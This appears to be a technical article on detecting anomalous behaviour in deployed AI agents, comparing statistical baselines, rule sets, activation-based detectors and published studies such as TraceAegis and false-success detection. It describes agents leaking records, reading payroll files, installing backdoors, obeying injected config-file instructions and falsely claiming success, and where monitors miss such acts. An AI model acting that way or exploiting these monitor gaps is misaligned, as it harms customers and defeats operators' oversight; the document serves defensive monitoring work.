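With λ at 0.25, today's reading has a weight of 25%, yesterday's 19% and the day before's 14%. E varies less than single readings do, by a factor of √(λ/(2 − λ)) in standard deviations, so its limits can be closer to the mean. Limits at 2.9 of these smaller standard deviations, or 8.8 calls on either side of 40, produce about one false alarm in 370 readings. The table compares the tests on counts that follow a straight line exactly:

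| Test | Rise of 5 calls a day | Rise of 1 call a day |
|---|---:|---:|
| Three sigma, seven-day rolling baseline | never | never |
| Three sigma, fixed baseline | day 5 | day 25 |
| Cumulative sum, fixed baseline | day 5 | day 13 |
| Weighted average, fixed baseline | day 4 | day 12 |

Some programs instead use the smoothed value as the baseline and compare each new reading with the previous E. This has the same problem as a rolling baseline. In case C with λ at 0.25, the new count settles at 20 calls above the previous E, as it does with the seven-day average.

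The cumulative tests are sensitive to errors in the baseline because they add up the same small error every day. If the operator estimates the mean from 30 days and the estimate is one standard error too low, about 1.5 calls, false alarms rise from one in 370 readings to about one in 180, according to an approximation from Bourazas. Dependence between days matters even more. In Bourazas's example, a test designed to give one false alarm in 200 readings gives one in 38 when each reading retains half of the previous day's deviation from the mean. The standard remedy is to predict each day from the days before and test the prediction errors.

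Skewed data affects the cumulative tests less than the three-sigma test, presumably because a total over many readings is closer to normally distributed than a single reading. In simulations by SigmaXL, strong skew cut the average time between false alarms from 370 readings to 55 for the three-sigma test, 161 for the cumulative sum and 266 for a weighted average with λ at 0.1.

A small allowance is a poor choice for large, sudden changes. Bourazas notes that engineers often run a three-sigma chart and a cumulative sum together. For the support agent, using both would cover the retry loop in case A and the slow growth in case C.

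### Which tools, and in what order

Case E is unusual because of the tool that the agent chose. A simple way to measure this is to score each call by how rarely the agent has used that tool before:

score = −log₂[(past calls to this tool + 1) / (all past calls + number of tools)]

Adding 1 avoids taking the logarithm of zero for a tool that the agent has never used. Each extra point means that the tool is half as common. Suppose the support agent has four tools and 20,000 past calls:

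| Tool | Past calls | Score of the next call |
|---|---:|---:|
| Find a customer | 12,000 | 0.7 |
| Send an email | 7,990 | 1.3 |
| Translate | 10 | 10.8 |
| Open payroll files | 0 | 14.3 |

A threshold of 12 would catch the first payroll read. But if the program updates its counts after every call, the score falls below 12 on the fifth read and the alerts stop, because the counts now include the earlier payroll reads as normal activity. The operator should therefore keep flagged calls out of the history until someone has reviewed them.

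A newly released tool causes the same alerts. If the company gives the agent a refund tool on Monday, the first refund scores 14.3, just like the first payroll read, even though the agent had 20,000 chances to use the payroll tool and none to use the refund tool. The program can correct for this by counting only the calls made since each tool became available. The first refund then scores 2.3 (one in five, with five tools), while the payroll read still scores 14.3. This method requires a record of when the agent received each tool. It would also miss a tool that someone added without permission, so a rule should check new tools against an approved list.

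Frequencies don't capture order, so they would miss an agent that briefly widens an access permission to run a query. To detect this, the monitoring program can store every short sequence of calls from normal runs and look for new ones. Stephanie Forrest and colleagues proposed this method in 1996 for Unix programs, using system calls, which are the requests a program makes to the operating system. They recorded only the order of the calls and ignored their arguments.

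For an agent, the program could slide a window of three calls along each run. A run of ten calls contains eight of these triples, and its score could be the share that never appear in the history. Changing one call in the middle of the run alters three triples, so even a small change affects the score noticeably. Longer windows describe the order more precisely but need far more history. Ten tools allow 1,000 possible triples but a million possible sequences of six, so many harmless sequences of six would be missing from the history.

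This kind of profile suits a program that follows a fixed procedure better than an agent that improvises. It is also poor at detecting runs that end too early, because an agent that gives up after three ordinary calls has still produced an ordinary sequence. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) tested a profile of pairs on 660 runs by a customer-service agent. In most of the failed runs, the agent gave up or handed the customer to a human without finishing the task. The profile's score combined the share of tool-to-tool steps that never occurred in successful runs with a measure of immediate repetition. Its AUROC, the probability that it scores a random failed run above a random successful one, was 0.62, compared with 0.50 for guessing.

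### Learning rules from normal runs

*TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) uses both the order and the content of tool calls. It needs only the tool calls, inputs and outputs that a gateway records, and it learns from runs that the operator considers normal.

One of their test agents directs patients to hospital departments. It calls one tool to get a list of symptom keywords, another to recommend departments, and then one tool per department to fetch instructions for the visit. A patient with ankle pain and psychological distress needs both orthopaedics and psychiatry, and the agent may call the tools for those departments in either order. A plain sequence profile would accept both orders only if both appeared in the data used to build it.

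TraceAegis avoids some of this by arranging the tools in levels. It first gives each tool the earliest position at which it occurs in any normal run. It then adjusts the levels until they are consistent across all the runs, so tools that occur in either order share a level. For example, orthopaedics and psychiatry can both come third, so both are on the third level. TraceAegis then splits the run into two shorter paths, one ending in orthopaedics and one in psychiatry.

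A language model then extracts the conditions for each path. If knee pain led to orthopaedics in one run and arm pain did in another, the model merges these into a rule that either symptom justifies an orthopaedics visit. TraceAegis splits each new run in the same way and checks whether every path has occurred before. If so, a language model compares the run's details with the learned conditions. A run that sent a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department would pass the first check, which covers the order of steps, but fail the second.

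An analyst can read the rules to see why a run failed, and can correct a bad condition. TraceAegis combines the two families of detector, since it applies rules but derives them from a baseline of past behaviour, so it has some of a baseline's weaknesses. By design, new runs add relationships between tools without removing old ones, so a bad run in the training data could permanently widen what counts as normal.

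Liu and colleagues built a benchmark with the hospital agent and a second agent that handles purchase requests for a car manufacturer. Each scenario has 1,300 harmless traces and 300 abnormal ones. Half of the abnormal traces follow an unfamiliar, malicious sequence, such as searching the disk for sensitive files. The other half follow a familiar sequence with the wrong content, such as sending a patient with back pain to psychiatry. The main measure is F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is high only if both are high. These are the results with the language model DeepSeek-V3:

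| Scenario | F1, model alone | F1, with TraceAegis | Unfamiliar sequences caught | Wrong content caught |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Hospital | 0.850 | 0.965 | 141 of 150 | 148 of 150 |
| Purchasing | 0.842 | 0.932 | 150 of 150 | 130 of 150 |

The paper's introduction appears to swap the two scores, giving 0.93 for the hospital and 0.96 for purchasing. The smaller Gemma-3-27B scored much lower, with an F1 of 0.814 for the hospital and 0.739 for purchasing.

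Liu and colleagues also tested TraceAegis on a company's internal agent for finding software vulnerabilities, which normally works through five stages. A red team (people employed to attack the company's own systems) hid instructions in a configuration file that the agent would read. Some attacks made the agent write its report before verifying its findings, and others replaced a web link with a script that opened an outside connection. TraceAegis caught 132 of 140 such anomalies (94%). Liu and colleagues don't report a false positive count or rate for this test, so we can't tell how many harmless runs the system would also have flagged.

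The benchmark has a similar gap, because it covers only agents with narrow, regular workflows. Its precision and accuracy figures are consistent with a test set of roughly 300 harmless and 300 abnormal traces, with about 10 harmless traces flagged for the hospital agent and 21 for the purchasing agent, which would be a false-positive rate of 3% to 7%. A support agent whose customers can ask for anything would probably produce many more harmless paths the system had never recorded.

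The synthetic anomalies may also be too easy to detect. Harmless hospital traces average 4.67 calls, malicious ones 3.41, and those with the wrong content 6.63, and a detector could get some of the answers right just by counting calls. When Liu and colleagues removed the learned conditions from the hospital test, recall with DeepSeek-V3 was still 0.917, so the system caught at least 125 of the 150 traces that supposedly differ only in content. Trace length may partly explain this result. Comparing TraceAegis with a detector that only counts calls would help to settle this, but the paper doesn't include such a comparison.

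TraceAegis should catch the payroll reads in case E, because no normal path includes that tool. It might catch the leak in case B if the learned conditions cover who may receive a customer's record. It is less likely to catch case C, where each run may look acceptable and the problem is the growth from day to day.

### Several measures at once

An operator who tests ten independent measures at three sigma will get a false positive on about 2.7% of days, even if every measure is normally distributed. Separate tests also miss unusual combinations of values. Suppose an agent's calls and tokens usually rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.9. A day with calls two standard deviations above average and tokens two below is very unusual, but neither value triggers an alert.

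The Mahalanobis distance measures how unusual the combination is. For two measures with z-scores z₁ and z₂ and a correlation of ρ, it is

D = √[(z₁² − 2ρz₁z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − ρ²)]

The distance is 2.1 on a day when both z-scores are 2, and 8.9 on a day when one is 2 and the other is −2. For two normally distributed measures, a limit of 3.44 gives the usual false-positive rate of 0.27%, so the program would flag only the second day.

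With more measures, the formula uses a matrix of all the variances and covariances. Ten measures require 55 of these, too many to estimate well from a month of daily records. Combining measures can also hide a problem in one of them. Suppose that one of ten uncorrelated measures is four standard deviations from its mean and the other nine are typical. The combined distance is about 5.0, below the limit of 5.2, although a three-sigma test of that measure alone would have flagged it.

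The distance doesn't solve case D either. If customer messages and calls both rise 6.25 standard deviations above their averages at the end of the quarter, the distance is 6.4, which still triggers an alert. Calls per run are still the better measure here.

An isolation forest does not assume a particular distribution. The program picks a random measure and a random cutoff between its lowest and highest values, then divides the runs at that cutoff. It repeats this within each group until every run is alone, which produces one tree. It builds many trees and gives a high score to runs that took few divisions to isolate. If ordinary runs make between 2 and 12 calls and one run makes 300, a random cutoff on the number of calls separates that run from the rest about 97% of the time. Because each division uses only one measure, the method is less suited to detecting unusual combinations, such as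 many calls with few tokens.

A one-class boundary is a line, or a surface when there are more measures, that the program draws around most of the normal runs. It treats new runs outside the boundary as anomalies. The boundary can have several separate parts, which helps when an agent does different kinds of work. In the earlier mix of archive summaries (about 40 file reads) and password resets (about 2), a run with 21 reads is exactly average, so its z-score is 0, yet it is unusual for either task. A flexible boundary can leave such a run outside. The operator sets how tightly the boundary fits, but one that follows every past run closely will reject many harmless new ones.

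### A baseline inside the model

Naagarajan and Streif measure distance from normal behaviour in a language model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes as it processes text. Their detector records the final layer's activations just before the agent takes each step. For Llama-3.1-8B, the model in their main test, this is a list of 4,096 numbers.

The baseline comes only from trusted runs, meaning runs that the operator knows succeeded. For each of the 4,096 positions, the program computes the mean and standard deviation over the steps of those runs. It then converts each number in a new step to a z-score and combines them:

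step score = √[(z₁² + z₂² + … + z_d²) / d]

where d is the length of the list. A typical step scores around 1. Unlike the Mahalanobis distance, this formula ignores correlations, which spares the program from estimating more than eight million covariances. The score of a run is the highest score of any of its steps.

The alert threshold is a quantile of the trusted runs' scores, such as the value that 10% of them exceed. Neither the baseline nor the threshold requires examples of failure.

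The main test used the same 660 customer-service runs as the sequence profile. The agent dealt with simulated airline and retail customers, and a run succeeded only if it left the company's database in the right state. Naagarajan and Streif scored each trusted run against a baseline that excluded it, and compared several detectors:

| What the detector uses | AUROC |
|---|---:|
| Activations | 0.79 |
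| Number of steps | 0.72 |
| Repeated calls and repeated text | 0.67 |
| Length of the transcript | 0.64 |
| Tool-to-tool steps absent from successful runs | 0.62 |
| Meaning of the agent's messages, compared with trusted runs | 0.55 |

The activations did best, but counting steps came close. Correcting for transcript length lowered the activations' score from 0.79 to 0.68. A separate comparison of 73 failures without any tool error against 62 successes gave a score of 0.62, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.52 to 0.72. Operators most need help with these failures, but the detector is only modestly better than chance at separating them from successes.

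Results on other tasks were mixed. On school mathematics problems, the activations of Qwen2.5-7B gave an AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.58 for the text of its answers. With Mistral-Small-24B, the text did slightly better, at 0.67 compared with 0.63 for the activations.

The baseline was fairly robust. In a smaller set of 165 runs, adding failed runs to the trusted ones until they made up 30% of the total hardly changed the result, probably because most steps in a failed run are normal. Changing how randomly the agent chose its words lowered the AUROC from 0.82 to 0.79 with the old baseline, and a new baseline raised it to 0.81. However, AUROC measures only ranking, so these figures don't show how many false positives the old threshold would have caused. Naagarajan and Streif recommend a separate baseline for each deployment, with periodic checks, because a baseline built for one agent doesn't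 reliably work for another.

The test agent also failed in 596 of the 660 runs, which makes it much worse than anything a company would want to deploy. A better agent might fail in subtler ways. Most companies couldn't use this detector, because they reach their models through a provider's interface that doesn't return activations. The provider could use it, and so could an operator that runs an open-weight model on its own machines.

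The paper's advice on simple comparisons also applies to detectors that try to name the step at which a run went wrong, which would save an analyst a lot of reading. On three of the customer-service test sets, a rule that always named the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time, better than any of the methods tested there, largely because the labels put an omission at the point where the agent gave up. Replaying the runs could confirm a decisive step in only 66 of the 596 failures, and on failures with a confirmed step, naming a fixed position did little better than chance. An operator should check whether a complicated detector does better than counting steps before paying for it.

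## How do rules and baselines compare on the same behaviour?

The table shows what four of the detectors would do in the five cases, with the rule set's threshold at 60 points and the tool-frequency threshold at 12. Both three-sigma tests use the calls in the support agent's busiest hour, one with a seven-day rolling baseline and the other with a fixed one.

| Case | Rule set | Three sigma, rolling baseline | Three sigma, fixed baseline | Tool frequency |
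|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: retry loop | alert | alert | alert | miss |
| B: emailed record | alert | miss | miss | miss |
| C: growing copies | miss | miss | alert from day 5 | miss |
| D: quarter-end surge | no alert, correctly | false positive | false positive | no alert, correctly |
| E: payroll files | miss | miss | miss | alert |

No detector gets all five cases right, and because the cases are invented, the number each gets right means little. Much of the difference in verdicts comes from what each detector measures. The rule set catches the emailed record because only it uses the message's recipient and contents. A three-sigma test of emails to unknown addresses could also catch it if such emails were rare. One more rule would catch the payroll reads, but someone would have to think of writing it.

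The choice of method matters more in case C. The rule set's limit of 100 calls is a guess, while the fixed baseline's limit of 64 comes from the agent's own records. The baseline therefore issues an alert eight days before the call rule adds any points. The same limit causes the false positive in case D, where 90 harmless calls fall between the two limits.

Rules work from the agent's first day. The tool-frequency baseline also gives scores immediately, but with four tools and no history, every tool scores 2. An unused tool can't reach a score of 12 until the agent has made about 4,100 calls to its other tools, because 2^12 is 4,096.

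Baselines can make up for this slow start by catching behaviour that nobody listed, but only if the operator has chosen a measure that reflects it. Call counts, for example, miss the payroll reads, just as the rules do. The advantage of baselines is that one measure can cover many behaviours. Tool frequency would flag the first use of any long-neglected tool, while the rule set needs a rule that mentions payroll files to catch the payroll reads.

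A baseline has difficulty detecting a single forbidden act, such as sending a forbidden email, unless the operator counts that act separately. But then any count above zero is an anomaly, so the test is a rule.

Rules usually give an analyst a better explanation, because the alert can include the rule that matched. A z-score of 32.5 shows only that the agent made far more calls than usual, so the analyst still has to find the runs responsible. The difference is smaller when the baseline measures something narrow. For example, a tool-frequency alert that identifies the payroll tool is as clear as any rule.

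Both methods need upkeep. Without it, rules tend to produce too few alerts and baselines too many. If an update renames an attribute, a rule that uses the old name stops matching, while a call count that uses it drops to zero and triggers an alert. If the agent's legitimate work grows, the fixed baseline starts to produce false positives, while the rule about 100 calls adds no points until the count reaches that threshold.

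### What the published tests compare

Invented cases can't show how often either method works. The best evidence would come from running a weighted rule set and a three-sigma test on the same records from a production agent, after someone had checked which runs went wrong. None of the four studies discussed here does this.

Felicia and colleagues compare hand-written patterns with an LLM judge. *Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories* (Pathak, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) tests models of normal behaviour alongside classifiers trained on labelled failures. *MAADBench* (Ma, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) does the same with more detectors. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) compares text classifiers with LLM judges, and one of the classifiers works much like a weighted rule set.

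| Study | Main test data | Share that is bad | What makes a run or action bad |
|---|---|---:|---|
| Felicia and colleagues | 216 coding runs written by language models | 50% | the model had instructions to write a violation |
| Pathak and colleagues | two applications, with 4,725 and 894 runs | 62% and 64% | an error, a repeated call or an unexpected path |
| Ma and colleagues | 17,180 actions in escape-room puzzles | 20% | a wrong answer |
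| Advani | 9,876 simulated customer-service runs | 6% | the task failed but the agent claimed success |

These studies can show how well one approach works under known conditions, and sometimes why it fails. We can't use them to rank rules against baselines, because a difference in results between two studies could come from the agents, the labels or the share of bad runs.

### Hand-written patterns

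Felicia and colleagues' test runs come in pairs. In the clean run, the agent completes a coding task as asked. In the rogue run, it does something unauthorised at a chosen step, such as sending out credentials or installing a backdoor. The 847 patterns are regular expressions, which match particular forms of text, taken from OWASP, MITRE ATT&CK and Semgrep, three public security collections. A second rule set has 23 constraints, such as a ban on writing files outside the agent's permitted area. The judge, GPT-4.1-mini, is given each step together with the five before it.

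The published percentages correspond to these counts:

| Detector | Rogue runs flagged (of 108) | Clean runs flagged (of 108) | Likelihood ratio of an alert |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 847 patterns | 93 | 84 | 1.1 |
| 23 constraints | 26 | 27 | 1.0 |
| Patterns first, judge for unclear steps | 82 | 48 | 1.7 |
| LLM judge | 103 | 6 | 17 |

The patterns flag 86% of rogue runs and 78% of clean ones, so an alert from them is almost no evidence that anything is wrong: it is only 1.1 times as likely in a rogue run as in a clean one. The judge flags 95.4% of rogue runs and 5.6% of clean ones, so its alert multiplies the odds that a run is rogue by 17. Felicia and colleagues project a precision of 60% for the judge and 9% for the patterns if 8.1% of runs were rogue instead of half.

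The number of patterns alone may explain their false positives. If each pattern independently flagged one clean run in 560, all 847 together would flag 78% of clean runs, even though each could look excellent when tested alone. Scano and colleagues saw a similar effect in the Core Rule Set, where switching on every rule made detection worse until they fitted the weights. Felicia and colleagues report a single result for the patterns and don't fit any weights, so their test doesn't show how well a weighted version would do.

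They also measured how often a detector's first alert in the rogue runs it flagged came at the step where the agent went rogue or within the next three. The share was 89% for the judge and 23% for the patterns, while choosing a step at random would give 24%. On average, the patterns fired five steps before the agent did anything wrong, so most of their apparent successes were false alarms in runs that happened to go bad later. A test that checks only whether the detector flagged the run would count these as correct.

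Felicia and colleagues conclude that pattern-based monitors as a class are unsuited to real-time oversight, which is a broad claim to base on two rule sets. Of the two, the 23 constraints are closer to what defenders of rules recommend, because they describe actions such as contacting a domain outside an approved list. They still flagged as many clean runs as rogue ones. Part of the problem was that they caught nothing in two of the six categories of violation, privilege escalation and resource hijacking. A rule set written for one agent's tools and checked against its ordinary runs might do much better, but the study doesn't include one.

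The judge's advantage is also less certain than it appears in the table. On a larger set of 1,278 runs, the false-positive rate was 18.6% for the patterns and 36.4% for the judge, and the judge's recall was only 62%. Felicia and colleagues explain that the clean runs in this set were artificially easy for the patterns, which had been developed on the same templates. They also say the runs were artificially hard for the judge, but they don't explain why. Their first point is a good reason to distrust the patterns' result on this set. The judge's false-positive rate, however, was 6% on one set of templates and 36% on another, so an operator should test a judge on the company's own runs before relying on it.

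### Labels that give the answer away

A detector's high score is weak evidence when the detector can derive the label from the same facts that define it. The study by Pathak and colleagues shows how easily such circular labels can arise.

They used OpenTelemetry to trace two multi-agent applications, one that answered questions about the stock market and one that did research and wrote reports. They varied the questions, the instructions and the language model, and reduced each trace to 16 features, including token counts, durations and numbers of calls. They trained the detectors on 70% of the runs, tuned them on 15% and tested them on the rest.

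XGBoost, the most accurate detector, builds many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. The false-positive rates below follow from the published precision, recall and numbers of anomalies:

| Detector | Learns from | Accuracy, stock market | False positives | Accuracy, research | False positives |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| XGBoost | normal and anomalous runs | 98.0% | 0.4% | 94.8% | 12% |
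| One-class boundary | normal runs | 96.5% | 3.3% | 89.6% | 24% |
| Isolation forest | normal runs | 89.1% | 23% | 88.9% | 16% |
| Clustering | unlabelled runs | 85.3% | 31% | 83.0% | 14% |

Accuracy makes detectors look better than they are here, because more than 60% of the runs are anomalous. A program that flagged every run would be right more than 60% of the time. On the research application, the one-class model is almost 90% accurate but flags a quarter of the normal runs.

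The paper reports a total of 4,275 stock-market runs, but its 1,804 normal and 2,921 anomalous runs add up to 4,725. The second total is almost certainly right, and the first probably has two digits swapped. Multiplying 525 questions by three sets of instructions and three language models also gives 4,725, and a test set of 15% of those runs fits the published accuracies.

The labels are a more serious problem. Pathak and colleagues call a run anomalous if its trace contains an error, if it departs from the path an expert expected for that question, or if it calls any agent or tool more than once. A run in which a support agent looked up two customers would be anomalous by the last criterion. About half of the anomalous stock-market runs (1,484 of 2,921) contain a repeated call.

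The number of tool calls, the total number of steps and the number of distinct steps were consistently among the most influential features. The stock-market application has nine tools, so any run with ten tool calls must have repeated one. More generally, a run with more steps than distinct steps has repeated something. A detector can therefore infer much of the label from these counts, and a rule that compares two of them might do nearly as well as XGBoost. As with the test of TraceAegis, a comparison with a detector that only counts calls would settle this.

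Errors don't need a trained detector either, because the trace already marks them. The truly silent failures are those where the agent takes a wrong path without an error or a repeat, and the models tended to miss these. XGBoost missed 13 of the 438 anomalies in the stock-market test, and the one-class model missed the same 13 and three more. The published counts imply that at least 192 of the 2,921 anomalous runs had neither an error nor a repeat (2,921 − 1,484 − 1,245), or about 29 in the test set. Assuming all 13 misses were silent failures, XGBoost missed nearly half of the silent failures if their true number is close to that minimum, or about 6% if most anomalies without a repeat also had no error.

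Pathak and colleagues also claim that their models outperform the agreement between human annotators, but they compare the models' accuracy with the annotators' Cohen's kappa, which, unlike accuracy, discounts agreement by chance. Measured by kappa, XGBoost scores about 0.96 on the stock-market runs, slightly below the annotators' 0.976.

### Baselines when the labels are independent

Ma and colleagues avoid circular labels by giving agents tasks with known answers. A team of agents must solve puzzles to escape a simulated room. For each puzzle, the agents pick the real clue from among fakes, solve the maths or coding problem in it, find the right instrument and adjust its reading. A program sets the correct answers when it creates the puzzle and later compares each action with them, so the labels don't depend on how many calls the agents made or how they worded their messages.

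The full dataset has 5,200 traces from teams running on five language models: Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4. Ma and colleagues tested 25 detectors on 17,180 actions, of which 19.7% were wrong. Several of the detectors resemble baselines because they learn only from correct actions or from unlabelled ones, but none is a hand-written rule set or a three-sigma test. Depending on the detector, the inputs include durations, token counts, numerical summaries of the text and the network of exchanges between agents.

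The scores below are AUROCs, so 0.50 is guessing. The last column averages the scores within each of the seven types of action:

| Detector | Learns from | All actions together | Within one type of action |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Isolation forest | unlabelled actions | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| Gemma 4 31B, a language model | no examples | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| One-class boundary (OC-SVM) | correct actions | 0.60 | 0.61 |
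| DOMINANT, a network model | correct actions | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| DeepSAD, a neural network | a small set of labelled errors as well | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| XGBoost | labelled actions of both kinds | 0.88 | 0.78 |

Most of the detectors that use no labelled errors do little better than guessing. The isolation forest had an accuracy of 89% in both of Pathak and colleagues' applications, but its AUROC here is only 0.54. Accuracy and AUROC are different measures, and the tasks differ too, but we would expect a drop like this if call counts revealed the label in Pathak and colleagues' study and not in this one.

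The apparent exception, DOMINANT, has a misleading score of 0.70 because some types of action are much harder than others. The agents are right 99.5% of the time when they check whether a puzzle is solved, but only 57% of the time when they work out the final reading. A detector can therefore score well by flagging the harder types, even if it can't tell a correct final reading from a wrong one. Within a single type, DOMINANT averages 0.45, slightly worse than guessing. An operator could be misled in the same way by testing a detector on password resets and archive summaries together when one of those tasks fails far more often.

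Labelled errors help a great deal, although the study may exaggerate how much. Ma and colleagues divided the data by action, so the training and test sets can contain different actions from the same run. The text summary of each action includes the outputs of earlier actions in that run, which might let a classifier recognise a run it was trained on. For the accuracy figures, they also set each cutoff using the known number of errors in the test set, which an operator wouldn't have. This doesn't affect the AUROCs, which don't use a cutoff.

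Even good detectors often flag a problem late. The first error is usually the important one for an analyst trying to find the cause, but when one error led to others in the same puzzle, the detectors caught an average of 29% of the first errors and 47% of those in the middle.

Ma and colleagues also scored the detectors separately on runs from each of the five underlying models. One language-model detector's AUROC varied by almost 0.38 across the models, while the scores of detectors trained on labelled errors varied less. Errors were generally easier to detect in runs by DeepSeek-R1 than in those by the GPT models. But the training data included all five models, so this test doesn't show how much a detector's performance would drop if an operator switched an agent to a new model.

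### Weighted phrases and false claims of success

Advani tests detectors on models they weren't trained on. The study concerns false success, where an agent claims to have finished a task it hasn't. For example, an airline agent might announce a refund that isn't in the company's database. The main test uses public results from tau2-bench, a benchmark in which agents from eight model families serve simulated customers. Of 9,876 runs, 1,730 failed, and in 616 of those the agent claimed success.

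The simplest of Advani's detectors works much like a weighted rule set. It scores words and pairs of neighbouring words by how often they appear in a run and how rare they are elsewhere. It then multiplies each score by a fitted weight and adds up the results. In effect, every phrase is a rule, and the program has learned its points from labelled runs. The table shows how well this detector and XGBoost separate false successes from real ones:

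| Runs in the test | AUROC, weighted phrases | AUROC, XGBoost on the same phrases |
|---|---:|---:|
| A random selection | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| A model family absent from training | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Tasks absent from training | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Airline after training on retail, or the reverse | 0.70 | 0.67 |

These detectors perform slightly worse on a new model and much worse in a new line of business. With 100 labelled examples of each outcome from the new domain, the simpler weighted-phrase detector rose to 0.83, while XGBoost fell to 0.54. This fits Dawes's observation that complicated weighting needs a lot of data, and suggests that an operator with few labelled runs should start with a plain sum.

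The LLM judges did worse. Advani tried five with several prompts, and none scored above 0.64. The best judge did no better when it also received the full task requirements. Advani attributes the poor results to judges treating a confident closing message as evidence of success. The judges included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the stronger models released since might do better.

The judge in Felicia and colleagues' main test may have done better because its task was quite different. A rogue coding agent's harmful command is in the text that the judge reads, but in a false success the problem may be something missing, such as a refund that the agent never issued. A rule that looks for a matching refund call whenever the agent announces a refund would be a more direct test than either a judge or a list of phrases. Advani likewise recommends checking claims against the state of the system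 when the stakes are high.

Advani reports that XGBoost finds four to eight times as many false successes as the best judge when both flag the same share of runs. This comparison is unfair to the judge because the two test sets have different base rates. When XGBoost flags 10% of runs, its recall is 72% and its precision 50%, which implies that about 7% of the runs were false successes. The judge's recall of 13% and precision of 58% imply that about 45% of its runs were. At that base rate, even a perfect judge that flags 10% of runs can find only 22% of the false successes. AUROC does not depend on the base rate, so the gap in AUROC still favours the text detectors, but their advantage is probably smaller than Advani claims.

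The labels may be circular here too. Advani's program labels a failed run as a false success if its closing message contains a phrase such as "has been" or "successfully" and no admission such as "I cannot". Those two phrases are also the most influential in the XGBoost detector. Successful runs didn't have to pass this filter. If only 60% of them would pass, a program that only applied the filter would have an AUROC of 0.70, because it would rank every false success above 40% of the real successes and tie with the rest. Advani should have included this program in the comparison.

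In Advani's other checks, a person who reviewed 200 of the labels agreed with 91.5% of them. Removing the 30 most influential phrases lowered the AUROC by only 0.001, and a detector that never received the closing message still scored 0.92. These two results suggest that the detectors use more than the label's own phrases. However, the phrase-removal test used a random selection of runs, and the test without the closing message appears to have done so too. A detector could then learn which tasks usually end in a false claim, so it would be better to repeat both tests on unseen tasks.

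A further test used only the sequence of calls and ignored the wording. In AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated personal apps, some coding agents record whether they believe they have succeeded, and separate tests check the result. XGBoost scored 0.95 on unseen tasks. But all 1,879 runs in this test had failed, so the detector was separating false claims of success from admitted failures. An operator needs to separate false claims of success from real successes, and this test doesn't show that the detector could do that.

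An operator with reviewed runs can make the comparison that all four studies lack. The operator tunes the rules and the three-sigma test to flag the same share of harmless runs, then counts the bad runs that each catches and the other misses. Twenty bad runs may not be enough to show which detector is better. If the rules caught four that the baseline missed, and missed none that the baseline caught, two equally good detectors would still produce a result at least this one-sided one time in eight. It takes six such runs, all caught by the same detector, to bring that chance below 5%.

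## How many alerts are false?

A detector's recall and false-positive rate don't determine its precision, which also depends on how common bad runs are. Suppose an operator checks N runs and a share b of them, the base rate, is harmful or failed. A detector with a recall of R and a false-positive rate of F correctly flags R × b × N runs and wrongly flags F × (1 − b) × N. Precision is the first number divided by the sum of both, and N cancels out:

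precision = R × b / [R × b + F × (1 − b)]

The LLM judge that Felicia and colleagues tested had a recall of 95.4% and a false-positive rate of 5.6%. If an operator ran it on 10,000 runs a day, it would produce these alerts:

| Base rate | Bad runs | Correct alerts | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 8.1% | 810 | 773 | 515 | 60% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 9.5 | 559 | 1.7% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 0.95 | 560 | 0.17% |

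The false alerts barely change between rows, while the correct ones fall from 773 to about one.

The row that applies depends on what the operator is looking for. The 8.1% is the share of rogue runs that Felicia and colleagues put into their full test set, so it isn't a measurement of any deployment. Failures can be more common. Advani studied customer-service runs in which 17.5% failed, and at that base rate 78% of the alerts would be right. Leaks like the emailed record in case B could easily be as rare as one run in 10,000, and the operator can't know the rate without first finding the leaks.

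*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) argued that false alarms are the limiting factor in an intrusion detector's performance, contrary to earlier belief. Axelsson (2000) illustrates why with a medical test that is 99% accurate, for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because far more healthy people than sick people test positive.

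The false-positive rate also limits the judge's precision. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, perfect recall would raise precision only from 0.17% to 0.18%, while halving the false-positive rate would double precision. For half the alerts to be right, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.01%, or one false alert per 10,000 harmless runs.

Showing that a detector is that good takes a large test. If the true false-positive rate is F, the chance of seeing no false positives in n harmless runs is about e^(−Fn), which drops to 5% when n = 3/F. An operator would need about 30,000 harmless runs with no false alerts to be reasonably confident that the rate is below 0.01%. Felicia and colleagues' test had only 108 harmless runs, so the 95% confidence interval for the judge's false-positive rate is 2.6% to 11.6%. The 60% precision in the first row is also uncertain and could be between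 42% and 76%.

### Grouping, context and a second check

The usual replies to Axelsson don't dispute the arithmetic. An operator can ease the base-rate problem by changing what the detector tests or what happens after an alert. A post from O'Reilly, the technical publisher, recommends better logs and more finely tuned detections. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies as a middle course between acting on every signal, which is expensive, and ignoring signals, which makes the detector useless. Waiting suits the growing copies in case C, where another day of records makes the pattern clearer, but not case B, where the customer's record has already left the company.

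Grouping alerts by incident helps when many false alerts share a cause. Suppose the 560 false alerts in the last row of the table come from 40 recurring causes, such as a weekly archive job that always looks suspicious. An analyst then has about 41 groups to investigate, one of which is usually real, and precision per group is about 2% instead of 0.17%. If every false alert has its own cause, grouping doesn't help. It can even lower precision, because a real incident that sets off ten alerts becomes a single group. The program might also group a real leak with the archive job, leading the analyst to close both together.

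A detector can use context to select the runs where harm is more likely, which raises the base rate. Suppose 2% of runs send email outside the company, and these include 80% of the harmful runs. If the judge reads only those 200 runs a day, the base rate rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 250. False alerts fall from 560 a day to 11, and precision rises to about 6%. But the judge never reads the other 20% of harmful runs, so overall recall falls from 95% to 76%.

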